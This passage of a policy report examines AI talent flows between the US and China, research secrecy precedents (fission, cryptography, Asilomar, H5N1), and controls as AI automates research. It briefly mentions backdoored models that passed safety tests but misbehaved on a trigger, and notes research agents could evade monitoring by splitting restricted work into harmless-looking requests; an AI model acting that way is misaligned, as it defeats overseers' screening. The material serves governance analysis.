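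The United States still attracts far more people from abroad than China does. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one person had moved the other way, even though China offers a new visa for scientists and generous research grants. China's growth therefore seems to come mostly from training and keeping its own researchers.

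DeepSeek's staff fit this pattern. *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation* (Zegart and Johnston, 2025) traced the careers of the people who wrote the company's first five main papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford University, added two more papers.

| | April 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Authors | 223 | 356 |
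| Authors whose affiliations they could establish | 201 | 271 |
| Those with careers only at Chinese institutions | 111 (55%) | 145 (54%) |
| Those with any US affiliation | 49 (24%) | 80 (30%) |
| Median citations per author | 249 | 681 |

Most of these researchers never needed an American visa, so stricter US immigration rules would not have stopped them. Staying at home didn't obviously make them weaker researchers, either. Stanford HAI notes that the median author of OpenAI's o1 report had 338 citations, not far above DeepSeek's median of 249 at the time.

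But foreign experience seems to matter more among the leading authors. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten have spent their whole careers in China. The 80 authors with US affiliations are also the most cited group.

Zegart and Johnston conclude that the United States has a retention problem because 70% of the DeepSeek authors who had moved between countries ended up in China. The sample can't support that conclusion by itself, because it includes only people who worked on a Chinese company's papers, who were likely to be in China. Xie and colleagues report that about 87% of Chinese citizens who earn American doctorates in science and engineering have stayed in the United States.

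A modest fall in that rate would make a large difference to China. American universities awarded about 5,800 science and engineering doctorates to Chinese students in 2020. If the share who stay fell from 87% to 77%, the number leaving would rise by more than three-quarters, from about 750 to about 1,330. These figures cover all of science and engineering, but the arithmetic would be the same for AI.

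Recent US policies could lower the rate. In 2020 President Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers whom officials linked to China's military, and in September 2025 he imposed a $100,000 charge on new applications for the H-1B, the main visa for skilled workers. The charge would add little to the cost of a $200 million hire at Meta, but a university or a small company might not be able to pay it. The Straits Times describes a role reversal in which the United States makes foreign researchers harder to hire while China competes for them.

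In March 2026 NeurIPS, the leading AI research conference, briefly refused papers from Chinese companies under US sanctions, according to Gordon. It backed down after Chinese organisations called for a boycott.

### Does expertise fade without practice?

If these restrictions stop people from moving, "what stops moving is the tacit layer", Li writes in *The new frontier in the US-China AI race* (2026). Tacit knowledge can also disappear if nobody practises it. During a worldwide halt, the number of people able to restart forbidden work might therefore shrink even without surveillance.

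The best-known argument for this is in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), by MacKenzie and Spinardi, who interviewed dozens of current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. Designers told them that computer models left out so much that a person had to judge when to trust the results. They said newcomers learned this judgement over years of working with experienced colleagues and seeing their designs tested. MacKenzie and Spinardi argued that if design and testing stopped for long enough, nuclear weapons would in an important sense be uninvented. A later generation would know that they were possible but would have to reinvent them.

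Later nuclear programmes were not much faster than the first. The Soviet Union took four years after the war to test a bomb, although spies had given it a detailed description of the American design. Britain took more than five years, although some of its scientists had worked on the American project. Both took this long partly because producing plutonium takes years, whatever the designers know.

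Two American episodes suggest that capable people can work out weapons physics again from public information, but that manufacturing skill can be lost. In the 1960s the Livermore weapons laboratory asked young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public information. In under three years they produced a design that experts thought would probably work. Four decades later, the government needed a secret material called Fogbank to refurbish old warheads but could no longer make it. The government had kept few records, and almost everyone who had made the material in the 1980s had left. When engineers rebuilt the process, they found that the original had depended on an impurity that nobody had known was important.

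AI is closer to the first episode than the second. A program fully records what the machine has to do, and anyone with suitable hardware can run an exact copy. If someone keeps the code, data and settings from a training run, later researchers have nothing like an unnoticed impurity to rediscover. Testing is also faster, since a researcher with eight chips can run an experiment overnight, while a nuclear designer might wait years for a test.

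Large training runs still depend on experience. When Meta trained its OPT-175B model in 2021 and 2022, hardware failures forced its engineers to restart the run by hand at least 35 times in two months. They also had to decide what to do when training became unstable. But Meta published the engineers' logbook, and other developers have described similar problems. Much of this knowledge was tacit only because nobody had written it down yet. Judgement about which small-scale ideas will work in very large models is harder to record, and is probably the knowledge most likely to fade.

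Even if skills did fade, a ban could not rely on it for a long time. Suppose nobody new enters the field and a share *d* of its experienced people retires or loses the necessary skill each year. After *t* years, the number left from an initial group of *N* is

N(1 − d)ᵗ.

If the number of technical staff at top companies fell from 5,000 by 10% a year, it would take 33 years to reach 150, the size of group that Luan thought could develop a frontier model. At 5% a year, it would take 68 years. It could take longer in practice, because people could still learn from old code.

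### Attraction and restriction compared

A state that wants to stay ahead has good reason to attract scientists rather than coerce them. The United States got decades of work from Paperclip recruits who had chosen to stay, whereas the Soviet Union got a few years from people it had taken by force. An exit ban can keep an engineer in the country, but it can't make her work hard or share her best ideas. It also discourages foreigners from coming, since they may not be sure they can leave.

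Attracting scientists carries a risk that restricting them doesn't, because some who come may be spies or may later take home what they have learned. The China Initiative was meant to reduce that risk, but its investigations were so broad that they frightened many people who had done nothing wrong. Investigating specific thefts would have caught people like Xu and Ding with much less damage. Qian would probably have stayed if the United States had left him alone, since he had applied for citizenship the year before officials accused him.

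If chip controls have failed and a government is relying on secrecy, hiring a rival's best researchers strengthens its own research and weakens the rival's. How much this slows the rival depends on how many good people it has left. The Soviet rocket programme managed without von Braun, and DeepSeek has stayed within months of the frontier with a team trained mostly in China. So recruiting researchers helps a great deal in building a lead, but it probably can't stop a country as large as China from making advanced AI.

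A worldwide halt couldn't rely on competition for researchers, because the United States and China would both be paying them to do the work it forbids. The Moscow centre is a better model, since it paid scientists to do other work in their own countries and gave foreigners some contact with laboratories that had been closed to them. But it depended on the host government, which kept some institutes closed and eventually ended the arrangement. It was also voluntary, and donors accepted that many scientists would go on doing some weapons work. A ban on dangerous AI research couldn't allow researchers to go on doing some of that research.

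Restriction fits a halt slightly better, because a government could use records of where its experts are to show that they aren't doing forbidden work. China's current travel limits don't provide that evidence, and extending them to spouses and children makes asylum even less practical for a whistleblower.

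## What would researchers have to change, and what would be lost?

Travel limits and recruitment affect where AI researchers work. If secrecy or a halt replaced chip controls, researchers would also have to change what they study and what they tell one another. US law gives the government little power to stop someone from publishing an AI method, so a lot would depend on whether researchers agreed to these changes.

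### What governments might ask of them

The mildest request is for researchers to finish a paper, record the date of their discovery and publish later. *The tension between openness and prudence in AI research* treats timing, content and audience as separate choices, so researchers could also publish their results without the code, or send the full paper only to people they trust. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) raised the idea of assessing the risks of some papers before publication, and of sharing certain results only among organisations that met security and ethics standards.

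Under the stricter system Scher proposes for a halt, organisations whose work came close to the forbidden kind would register their plans and send their results to outside inspectors before publishing. He expects software to do some of the screening, which could make it much faster than review by the committees that approve experiments on people. Researchers in these areas would also have to stop writing code in public repositories, because a reviewer can't hold back a method that is already online.

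The most demanding request from a government seeking a halt would be that researchers stop trying to lower the compute that training needs or to spread training over small sites, since even a secret method helps whoever holds it. Barnett and Scher suggest discouraging such work through rules, funding and social norms. Scher and colleagues would start with publication and funding, because most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. University groups would probably give up the most, since many of them study efficiency because they can't afford many chips.

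How much a delay achieves depends on whether researchers need one another's papers. Suppose each advance builds on the last published one and takes *m* months to develop. If everyone waits *d* months before publishing, a yearly *r*-fold fall in compute needs slows to

r^(m/(m + d)).

If each advance takes a year to build on the last, a six-month embargo would stretch that to eighteen months, and the compute needed would fall about 2.1-fold a year instead of 3-fold. The wait for the sixteen-chip cluster in the earlier example would grow from 5.7 years to 8.5. The real gain would be smaller, because people inside a company see their colleagues' results at once. If companies make most of the advances, an embargo would mostly leave outsiders six months behind and hardly slow the leaders.

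### Fission research in 1939 and 1940

Physicists tried to keep their work on nuclear fission secret, failed, and succeeded a year later. In early 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee in New York, feared that a splitting uranium atom would release enough neutrons to split others, and that such a chain reaction could power a bomb. *Scientists with a secret* (Weart, 1976) describes how Szilard tried to persuade other physicists not to publish. Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but went along with the majority of his colleagues, and they asked the *Physical Review* to hold their papers. A rival group in Washington promised to cooperate, as did leading British physicists. Under the plan, authors would still send papers to journals to prove who had been first, and laboratories in four countries would exchange manuscripts privately.

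Frédéric Joliot's group in Paris refused. They believed in open science, and they expected someone else to publish first, which could have cost them funding. The request had come from two refugees they saw as marginal, not from Fermi or Niels Bohr. They had also seen a news release that wrongly said Americans had announced their main result. After the refusal, in April 1939, the Americans let the *Physical Review* print their own papers. Joliot's group then published an estimate of the number of neutrons per fission, and scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments.

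In June 1940, as German troops were overrunning France, the physicist Gregory Breit persuaded American journals to send fission papers to a committee of scientists before printing them. Taking part was voluntary, and *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's 1945 account of the bomb project, praises the scientists for their complete cooperation. Breit expected the withheld papers to be published eventually, with their original dates, so that authors would get credit. Szilard had also suggested paying young physicists, who had no reputation yet and would lose the most by staying silent.

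The papers they held back contained important findings. One, by Louis Turner, pointed to plutonium, the easiest route to a bomb, although Turner hadn't realised this. Another result, from Fermi and Herbert Anderson, showed that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, so it would work in a reactor. German scientists measured this absorption wrongly, gave up on carbon and relied on heavy water, which they never had enough of. Weart thinks publishing the American figure could conceivably have changed the course of the war.

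The system had gaps as well. In June 1940 two Berkeley scientists published the first step towards plutonium, because they had not connected their work with fission. The silence was also a clue for the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov, who noticed in 1942 that American journals had stopped printing work on fission and warned Stalin that the Americans were probably building a bomb.

AI researchers would find this harder to repeat. In 1940 a war was under way, few laboratories could do the experiments, and nearly every important American physics paper went through one editor. AI researchers can post papers online without an editor's approval.

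### Cryptography papers in the early 1980s

The US National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American ones, worried in the 1970s that academic research would help other countries do the same. After a public row over secrecy orders on two inventions, a group of academics and the agency's lawyer designed a voluntary system. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, explains that authors could send a manuscript to the NSA when they sent it to a journal. The agency would explain, as far as it could, any changes it wanted. An author who disagreed could appeal to a panel of five, three of them chosen by the President's science adviser, and could ignore the panel's decision.

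One member of the group, George Davida, dissented. His own invention had been under a secrecy order, and he argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge with practical uses, and that a voluntary system might lead to a compulsory one.

By 1982 researchers had submitted about 46 papers to the NSA. It objected to two, and reached an agreement with the authors in both cases. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) calls the system a failure that researchers largely ignored. That seems too harsh, since Wallerstein says the field produced fewer than 100 papers a year. But the NSA saw only the papers that researchers chose to submit, and its greatest fear was that someone might not submit a breakthrough.

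A single person could also defeat the system. In 1989 the NSA objected to a paper by Ralph Merkle, who worked for Xerox. John Gilmore, a programmer, then distributed the paper over computer networks, to Merkle's displeasure. According to *Paper on Codes Is Sent Despite U.S. Objections*, a news report from the time, Gilmore couldn't face criminal charges. The NSA said it approved about 93% of the papers it received.

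Secrecy had not kept the field's biggest idea from spreading either. By 1974, British government codebreakers had worked out the essentials of public-key cryptography, which lets strangers communicate securely without first sharing a key. American academics published their own versions in 1976 and 1977.

Wallerstein warns that cryptography was unusual, with a few dozen researchers, few problem papers and a government agency that understood the subject. AI is a far larger field, and NeurIPS alone received more than 21,000 submissions in 2025. If reviewers objected to the same share of those as the NSA did of the first 46 papers it reviewed, they would dispute about 900.

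### Asilomar, 1975

In July 1974 leading biologists asked colleagues everywhere to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The following February about 140 scientists met at Asilomar in California and replaced the pause with safety rules. They kept a ban on the riskiest experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous germs. As far as anyone knows, every laboratory observed the pause, which delayed some experiments by about seven months.

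Researchers complied less consistently once commercial rewards were in sight. In 1977 a San Francisco team racing to copy the insulin gene used a DNA carrier that officials had not yet approved. The team later destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Scher and colleagues cite Asilomar as evidence that scientists may agree to prohibitions when they face a new danger they aren't sure they can contain. The comparison with AI is limited because the biologists at Asilomar gave up very little. They feared accidents rather than misuse of what they published, so they could go on publishing, and they expected to resume most of their work soon. Under a halt, AI researchers might have to give up their main line of work for decades.

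### The bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States and Japan, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. That December a US advisory board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details someone would need to repeat the work. The journals delayed publication, and in January flu researchers announced a 60-day pause in similar experiments. The pause ended up lasting a year.

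Nobody found a workable way to give the missing details only to the health officials and scientists who needed them. In March 2012 the board looked at revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously on Kawaoka's paper and by twelve votes to six on Fouchier's. *Give Me Convenience and Give Her Death* (2020) recounts that the Dutch government objected to publication and made Fouchier apply for an export licence, which it later granted. Both papers appeared by the end of June, with the key mutations included.

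Everyone complied, but this only delayed publication by about half a year. The board stepped in after both teams had finished their experiments and Fouchier had described his at a conference. From 2014 to 2017, the US government instead withheld new funding for some experiments of this kind. The board's late intervention is a reason to prefer Scher's idea of registering plans to a review of finished papers, although a plan is harder to judge than a result.

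### What AI developers publish now

AI companies already withhold a lot of their research, mostly for commercial reasons. In 2019 OpenAI delayed the full version of GPT-2 for almost nine months, citing the risk of misuse, but two recent graduates released a similar model before the delay ended. When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in 2023, it gave no details of the model's design, data or training method, citing both competition and safety. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Anthropic has said it generally doesn't publish research that improves capabilities, because it doesn't want to speed up progress.

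Outsiders know these rules only in part, from company statements and press reports, so they can't tell how strictly each company applies them. Developers averaged 58 out of 100 in 2024 and about 40 in 2025 on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores how much they disclose. The index's questions also changed between those years, so changes in what companies disclose may explain only part of the drop. Some Chinese developers are more open. DeepSeek, for example, published its R1 method in *Nature* in September 2025 after peer review.

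Companies don't always have a commercial reason to hide the research a treaty would restrict. Barnett cites papers on multi-site training, including Google's continuing work on a method called DiLoCo. Publishing details brings a company recognition and recruits, and this method may be of little use to a rival that lacks large data centres, though it could be much more useful to a group trying to evade a treaty.

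*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2021) reports a 2019 survey in which most machine-learning researchers agreed that institutions should review work before publication. Those familiar with AI safety were more likely to agree. But the question described this review as a serious discussion of ethics, not a power to block papers. When NeurIPS tried ethical review in 2020, it rejected four of more than 9,000 papers on ethical grounds.

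In a more recent sign of willingness, over 1,300 employees of frontier developers called on the US government in July 2026 to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination, according to IFP, a Washington think tank. Signing a letter is easier than giving up a paper. Still, it makes sense that they asked for coordination, since someone else may publish first if a researcher holds back alone, as Joliot feared.

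### The case for openness

Many AI researchers think secrecy would make AI more dangerous. More than 1,800 people signed a 2023 statement, organised by the Mozilla Foundation, that called the idea that only tight proprietary control can protect society "naive at best, dangerous at worst". Critics of secrecy argue that independent experts find flaws that a developer misses or doesn't want to find, that widely shared knowledge keeps a few companies from deciding everyone's future, and that the public can't hold anyone to account for systems it can't examine.

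Secrecy can let errors last longer. German fission scientists kept their mistake about carbon partly because nobody outside their programme could correct it. In AI, publication has let outsiders correct mistakes. In 2020 OpenAI published a rule for dividing compute between model size and training data. Two years later DeepMind showed that the rule made models too large for their data, and researchers at Epoch AI later found a mistake in DeepMind's own calculations. If OpenAI had kept its rule secret, it might have wasted compute for longer. Someone who wants a halt would count that as a benefit, but nobody would benefit from an unnoticed error in a safety test.

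Outside safety researchers also need access to the models they study. AI Frontiers' *The Hidden AI Frontier* (2025) points out that companies use their best models internally for months before release, when outsiders can't examine them. In August 2025, OpenAI had a model that could perform at gold-medal level in the most prestigious mathematics competition but did not plan to release it for months. The article accepts that such delays are useful because they leave time for testing and could let defenders fix weak software before attackers get the model. But a government can't use that time if it doesn't know the model exists.

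If companies keep the models that are best at research for themselves, their leaders could know far more than any regulator about what AI can do. If leading companies agreed not to publish, they would keep knowledge from terrorists and hostile states, but also from universities and new competitors. Government review doesn't solve this, because the agency that decides which papers are dangerous also gains power and may want the methods for itself. The NSA, for example, had an interest in other people's codes being breakable.

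An agency that works in secret can hide its own errors. Supporters of a halt reply that a private race would concentrate power even more, but citizens would still need a way to find out whether the reviewers are abusing their position.

### Can safety findings be separated from capability methods?

The usual compromise is to share findings about safety and hold back methods that make models more capable. In computer security, similarly, a researcher tells a software company about a flaw and publishes once the company has fixed it. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) warns AI researchers against simply adopting other fields' rules. The computer security rule, for example, would not work for a method that lets anyone train a dangerous model with fewer chips, because there is no fix to wait for.

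Separation works well for some kinds of information and badly for others.

| What a developer might share | How it helps safety | How it could help build stronger models |
|---|---|---|
| A warning that a model passed safety tests but misbehaved later | Others learn that their tests may fail | Very little |
| A test for a dangerous ability | Others can check their own models | It gives developers a target to train towards |
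| A model's full written reasoning | Outsiders can look for deception | Rivals can train on it |
| A method for making models follow instructions | Models do what users intend more often | The same method makes a better product |
| Model weights | Outsiders can study how the model works inside | Others can run the model and build on it |

Warnings are the easiest findings to share. In 2024, for example, researchers built models that passed every safety test but misbehaved when a particular trigger appeared. Anyone could learn from this without learning how to train a stronger model. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety problems and published the results without exchanging their training methods.

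Methods are much harder to separate. Safety researchers helped develop the technique of training models on human judgements of their answers because they wanted AI to do what people intended. The same technique later made ChatGPT useful enough to attract hundreds of millions of users. A reviewer who had blocked it to avoid speeding up the whole industry would also have slowed safety research.

Some safety work also depends on details that a developer wants to hide. A researcher who finds that a model deceives people will want to know which part of its training caused this. Developers could let outsiders examine weights and training records on their premises, and publish conclusions without revealing how the model was trained. That would preserve much of the checking, but only people approved by the company or a government could do it. The developer would also need to give up its veto over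 what they publish. Otherwise, it could allow reassuring findings and block embarrassing ones by calling them a security risk.

### Secrecy that also hides violations

Secrecy that keeps a rival from copying a method also keeps it from seeing whether anyone has broken an agreement. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, routinely reads scientific papers for signs of undeclared work. Scher thinks inspectors could do the same with AI. But if researchers everywhere stopped publishing, a laboratory that had abandoned forbidden work would look much like one that had hidden it. Flyorov could learn from physicists' silence in 1942 only because they had been publishing until shortly before.

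Government projects are harder still. Barnett points out that a state may refuse to let inspectors look for classified AI programmes, and that this is a problem even if the state has none, because its rivals can't confirm that.

Rivals have shared sensitive information before. Under START I, a nuclear arms treaty signed in 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the measurements their missiles transmitted during test flights, and the information needed to interpret them. Barnett suggests that governments could start with something milder in AI, by telling each other where their main data centres are and what their internal models can do, without having to explain how they trained those models. But even a test score can show rivals that a new approach works, as the release of o1 did.

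A ban on research needs closer inspection, because inspectors can't tell from a score which methods produced it. Under the draft agreement, a company with a secret training method would have to either disclose it to inspectors from a rival country to get it onto the list of approved methods, or stop using it for any run large enough to need approval. Automated code review could reduce what inspectors see, but the software would still need a list of the methods the agreement allows.

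The conflict eases if both sides really stop training larger models, since a method for training them is worth less when nobody may use it. It is worst in the years before an agreement, when each government still wants a lead and doesn't trust the other. Heavy security in those years could leave both with too little information to negotiate.

Some strategies work only if rivals can observe a country's AI projects. Barnett and Scher describe a stand-off in which states deter dangerous AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. This requires security strong enough to stop terrorists from stealing a model but weak enough for other governments to watch its progress, which is roughly level 3 on RAND's security scale. A government that wanted to protect its lead would aim for level 4 or 5, which would make it harder for rivals to tell whether it was keeping its promises.

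## What happens when AI systems do the research?

Secrecy rules, travel limits and reviews of papers all apply to human researchers, so they become less effective as AI systems take over the research. The leading developers are working towards automated AI research, in which AI systems largely carry out the research and development (R&D) themselves.

### How much AI research is automated?

Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that its model Claude had led 26% of the company's R&D work in August, up from 1% in March. People still provided high-level supervision of the work Claude led. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on the accuracy of those ratings. It appears in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, alongside measures of how well people oversee the company's AI agents and how the company divides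 its compute.

Other developers publish less comparable figures. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". This is a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI wants an automated researcher by March 2028, and says people still set its research priorities. Google says it uses AI to some degree in almost all work on code, technical design and research ideas, according to Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*

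The easiest part of AI's research work to measure is the code it writes. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company adopted in May 2026, compared with a few per cent before February 2025. But a person may still have chosen the experiment that the code runs. Anthropic has also tested Claude's ability to choose the next step, using difficult moments from real research sessions. Claude matched the human researcher's judgement 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

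METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026 to find out how much this was speeding up progress. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that, on well-defined tasks, Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4.

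METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. If so, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. Globaia, in another summary, says the gain came mainly from AI helping researchers, because AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training.

Secrecy about methods also makes it hard for outsiders to check how quickly research is becoming automated. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

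Staff surveys are a poor way to measure how much AI speeds up research. In May, METR (2026) criticised the sample size and framing of a survey that Anthropic had cited in an earlier risk report. METR's previous research had also shown that people find it hard to judge how much faster AI makes them.

### Do ideas or experiments limit progress?

AI research requires thinking and the compute to test ideas. AI systems can supply large amounts of thinking, so research could speed up enormously without more chips if thinking is the scarce input. If experiments are scarce instead, most of the additional AI systems would have to wait for chips to test their ideas.

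Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure which is true. They describe research effort *F* as a combination of research compute *K* and labour *L*:

F = (γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

The weight γ is the importance of compute, and σ measures how easily labour and compute can replace each other. If compute stays fixed, extra labour keeps raising research effort when σ is above 1, but effort reaches a ceiling when σ is below 1. The table shows how much effort would grow with fixed compute if the two inputs started out equally important.

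| Value of σ | Effort with 10 times the labour | Effort with 100 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 35 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 10 times |
| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 0 | No change | No change |

Whitfill and Wu fitted this model to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their estimate was 2.58 (the top row) when *K* was total research compute, and about zero (the bottom row) when *K* was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models.

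The results differ because compute became much cheaper relative to wages, but the largest models grew so fast that an experiment of that size became more expensive. Companies shifted their spending towards compute. Based on the price of compute, they seem to be replacing labor with cheaper compute, but based on the price of an experiment at that size, they seem to be paying more for something they can't do without.

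The data aren't enough to show which version is right. There are 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. That assumption especially undermines the second result, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, argued in 2025 that a shortage of compute probably wouldn't prevent a large acceleration in AI progress, because AI systems doing the research could design better experiments and learn more from small ones. Chan and colleagues, who include Davidson, are more cautious and call the evidence mixed. Researchers can already predict some results in large models from very small ones, but small tests can mislead because some methods help only at scale.

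The same dispute appears in estimates of how much faster researchers must work to double overall progress. In April 2026 Anthropic said this would take roughly a 40-fold uplift, about ten times what it was observing. Redwood Research replied in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* that about 5-fold would be enough.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that labour would have to speed up about 10-fold to double overall progress. She works at METR but did not take part in its assessment. Training compute did not grow faster, so methods would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour must speed up by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. She raises this to about 10 because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic staff informally report a similar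 uplift of 12-fold, but METR's criticism of such surveys applies here too.

Her result depends on the assumption that labour and experiments matter equally. If experiments had three-quarters of the weight instead of half, labour would have to speed up about 39 times (2.5⁴) for methods to improve 2.5 times as fast, which is almost exactly Anthropic's figure. Much of the disagreement could therefore come from how much weight each side gives to experiments.

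Later models have not resolved whether experimental compute will be a bottleneck. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experimental compute to future research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats it as one of several possible bottlenecks, along with human labour and the compute needed to train and run models. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR has so far found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

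Better AI can do more research, which produces better AI. Chan and colleagues describe this loop with a number *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, progress speeds up if *r* is above 1 and slows if it is below 1, because new ideas get harder to find. Estimates from three areas of AI research range from 1.2 to 1.9. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else got in the way, such as a shortage of experiments, progress would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half.

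### Tracking people

Expertise is hard to move while only people have it, but once a model has it, anyone with the weights can run as many copies as their chips allow. Barnett expects restrictions on human researchers to be far less effective from then on. A covert project would not need to hire a dozen specialists away from leading companies, so inspectors would find little evidence of it in employment records.

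It would also have fewer potential whistleblowers. If AI let 20 people do the work of 200, the yearly chance of exposure in the earlier example would fall from 87% to 18%.

AI systems have not yet taken over research. While people still choose the research directions and AI does more of the other work, the few who choose well become more valuable, and a government would have more reason to know where they are. If OpenAI meets its goal of building an automated AI researcher by 2028, tracking these people would be useful as a control for a few years at most.

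### Keeping secrets

Automated research should produce more secrets worth protecting. If algorithmic progress doubled in pace, from cutting compute needs 3-fold a year to 9-fold, a six-month lead would be worth a factor of 3 in compute instead of 1.7. But if a rival's research also doubled in speed, it could make six months' worth of today's progress in three. The lead would then shrink to three months and again be worth a factor of 1.7. Automation gives a developer a lasting advantage only if its rivals can't use AI researchers as good as its own.

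Other teams are also more likely to find the same method. In the earlier example, thirty teams each had a 5% chance of finding it within a year, so the chance that at least one would was 79%. If AI doubled each team's chance to 10%, the chance that at least one would find it would rise to 96%. The calculation assumes that the teams work independently, but teams that ask the same AI model for ideas will often get the same ones. Several might then find a method within weeks of each other, or all of them might miss it.

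Automation also makes stolen weights more useful, because a model that is good at AI research could help a thief work out how to build a better one. Weights are easier to guard than methods, but AI agents need access to a company's secrets to do secret research. The company must therefore control what each agent can read and where it can send information.

### Why chips matter more

Once AI can do the research, Scher writes, "only compute is needed". The Decoder reports that Anthropic has described a similar future where AI fully improves itself and only compute limits the pace. Chan and colleagues estimate that once AI reaches expert level, one leading developer's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, assuming the AI needs as much compute to run as today's systems. A country with seven times as much compute as its rival could then run about seven times as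 many of these AI researchers.

If a government had turned to algorithmic secrecy and tracking AI experts because chip controls had failed, automated AI research would weaken both substitutes and make the failure of chip controls more damaging.

How much a small hidden cluster could do depends on whether AI research is limited mainly by ideas or by large experiments, which is disputed. If each H100 could run two expert-level AI researchers, 16 H100s could run 32 of them around the clock, though any chip running an experiment could not run researchers at the same time. Such a group might make important discoveries if ideas are the main limit, but if large experiments are, it would produce many proposals it couldn't test.

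| Control | If experiments limit progress | If ideas limit progress |
|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Inspectors can concentrate on large clusters | Small hidden clusters matter too |
| Secrecy | Worth most for the results of large experiments | Weak, because a rival's AI can rediscover many methods |
| Tracking experts | Some use while people choose the experiments | Little use once AI has better ideas than people |
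| Controls on models able to do AI research | Useful, but a stolen model still needs many chips | Essential, because a stolen model supplies what was scarce |

The answer may depend on the type of research. About half of the methods Barnett studied needed no more than eight H100s, so small clusters deserve some attention whichever side is right. Finding out which methods work in the largest models will probably still require many chips.

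### Controlling the models instead

If AI systems do the research, governments could try to control them. The most direct way is to stop developers from building models that can do AI research. For example, Scher suggests that an agreement could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set level on tests of AI research.

Such tests can show that a model has an ability, but nobody can yet prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or a little more training may bring the ability out. Developers also have strong reasons to resist. Barnett points out that a model that speeds up research is less obviously dangerous than one that can do harm directly.

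The rule may also come too late. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. No state can prove that it has deleted every copy of a model, so a ban adopted after such models exist would have to be combined with other controls.

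One policy response is to secure model weights. A covert project would need both unmonitored chips and a capable model to automate its research, so keeping the model from it would help even if chip controls had failed. Governments could require stronger security for weights and restrict their release. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of countries that coordinate export controls, set a partial precedent in 2013 when it added some hacking software to its control list.

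Scher doubts that a company's security would stop a well-resourced state from stealing its model weights. Some developers also publish their weights, and the best open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. Unless the countries where those developers work agree to restrict releases, anyone could be able to download a model that can automate research within months after the first such model is built.

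Governments could also have AI services use software to screen users' prompts, models' answers and models' use of other programs for signs of restricted research. Many AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses, so Scher expects adding AI research to be easy. He thinks it would be much harder to prove to foreign inspectors that the screening covers everything.

Users could evade screening by disguising a project, for instance by splitting it into questions that each look harmless. The research agents might do this themselves. Screening also works only on monitored chips, and a model can run on so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor almost every cluster that could run one.

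A stricter version would allow chips to run only approved models. Inspectors would not need to interpret each request, but they would need confidence that the approved models couldn't do restricted research. Developers can remove relevant training data or train a model to refuse such requests, but neither method is reliable. Inspectors would also need a way to verify which model the chips were running. Scher's closest comparison is the software meant to stop people from copying films and music, which has a poor record.

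### Privacy

Scher argues that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than similar monitoring of people. An inspector could record everything a company's AI research agents do without following an employee home or asking about her family abroad. If AI did most of the research, a government could learn more from these records than from interviewing thousands of researchers.

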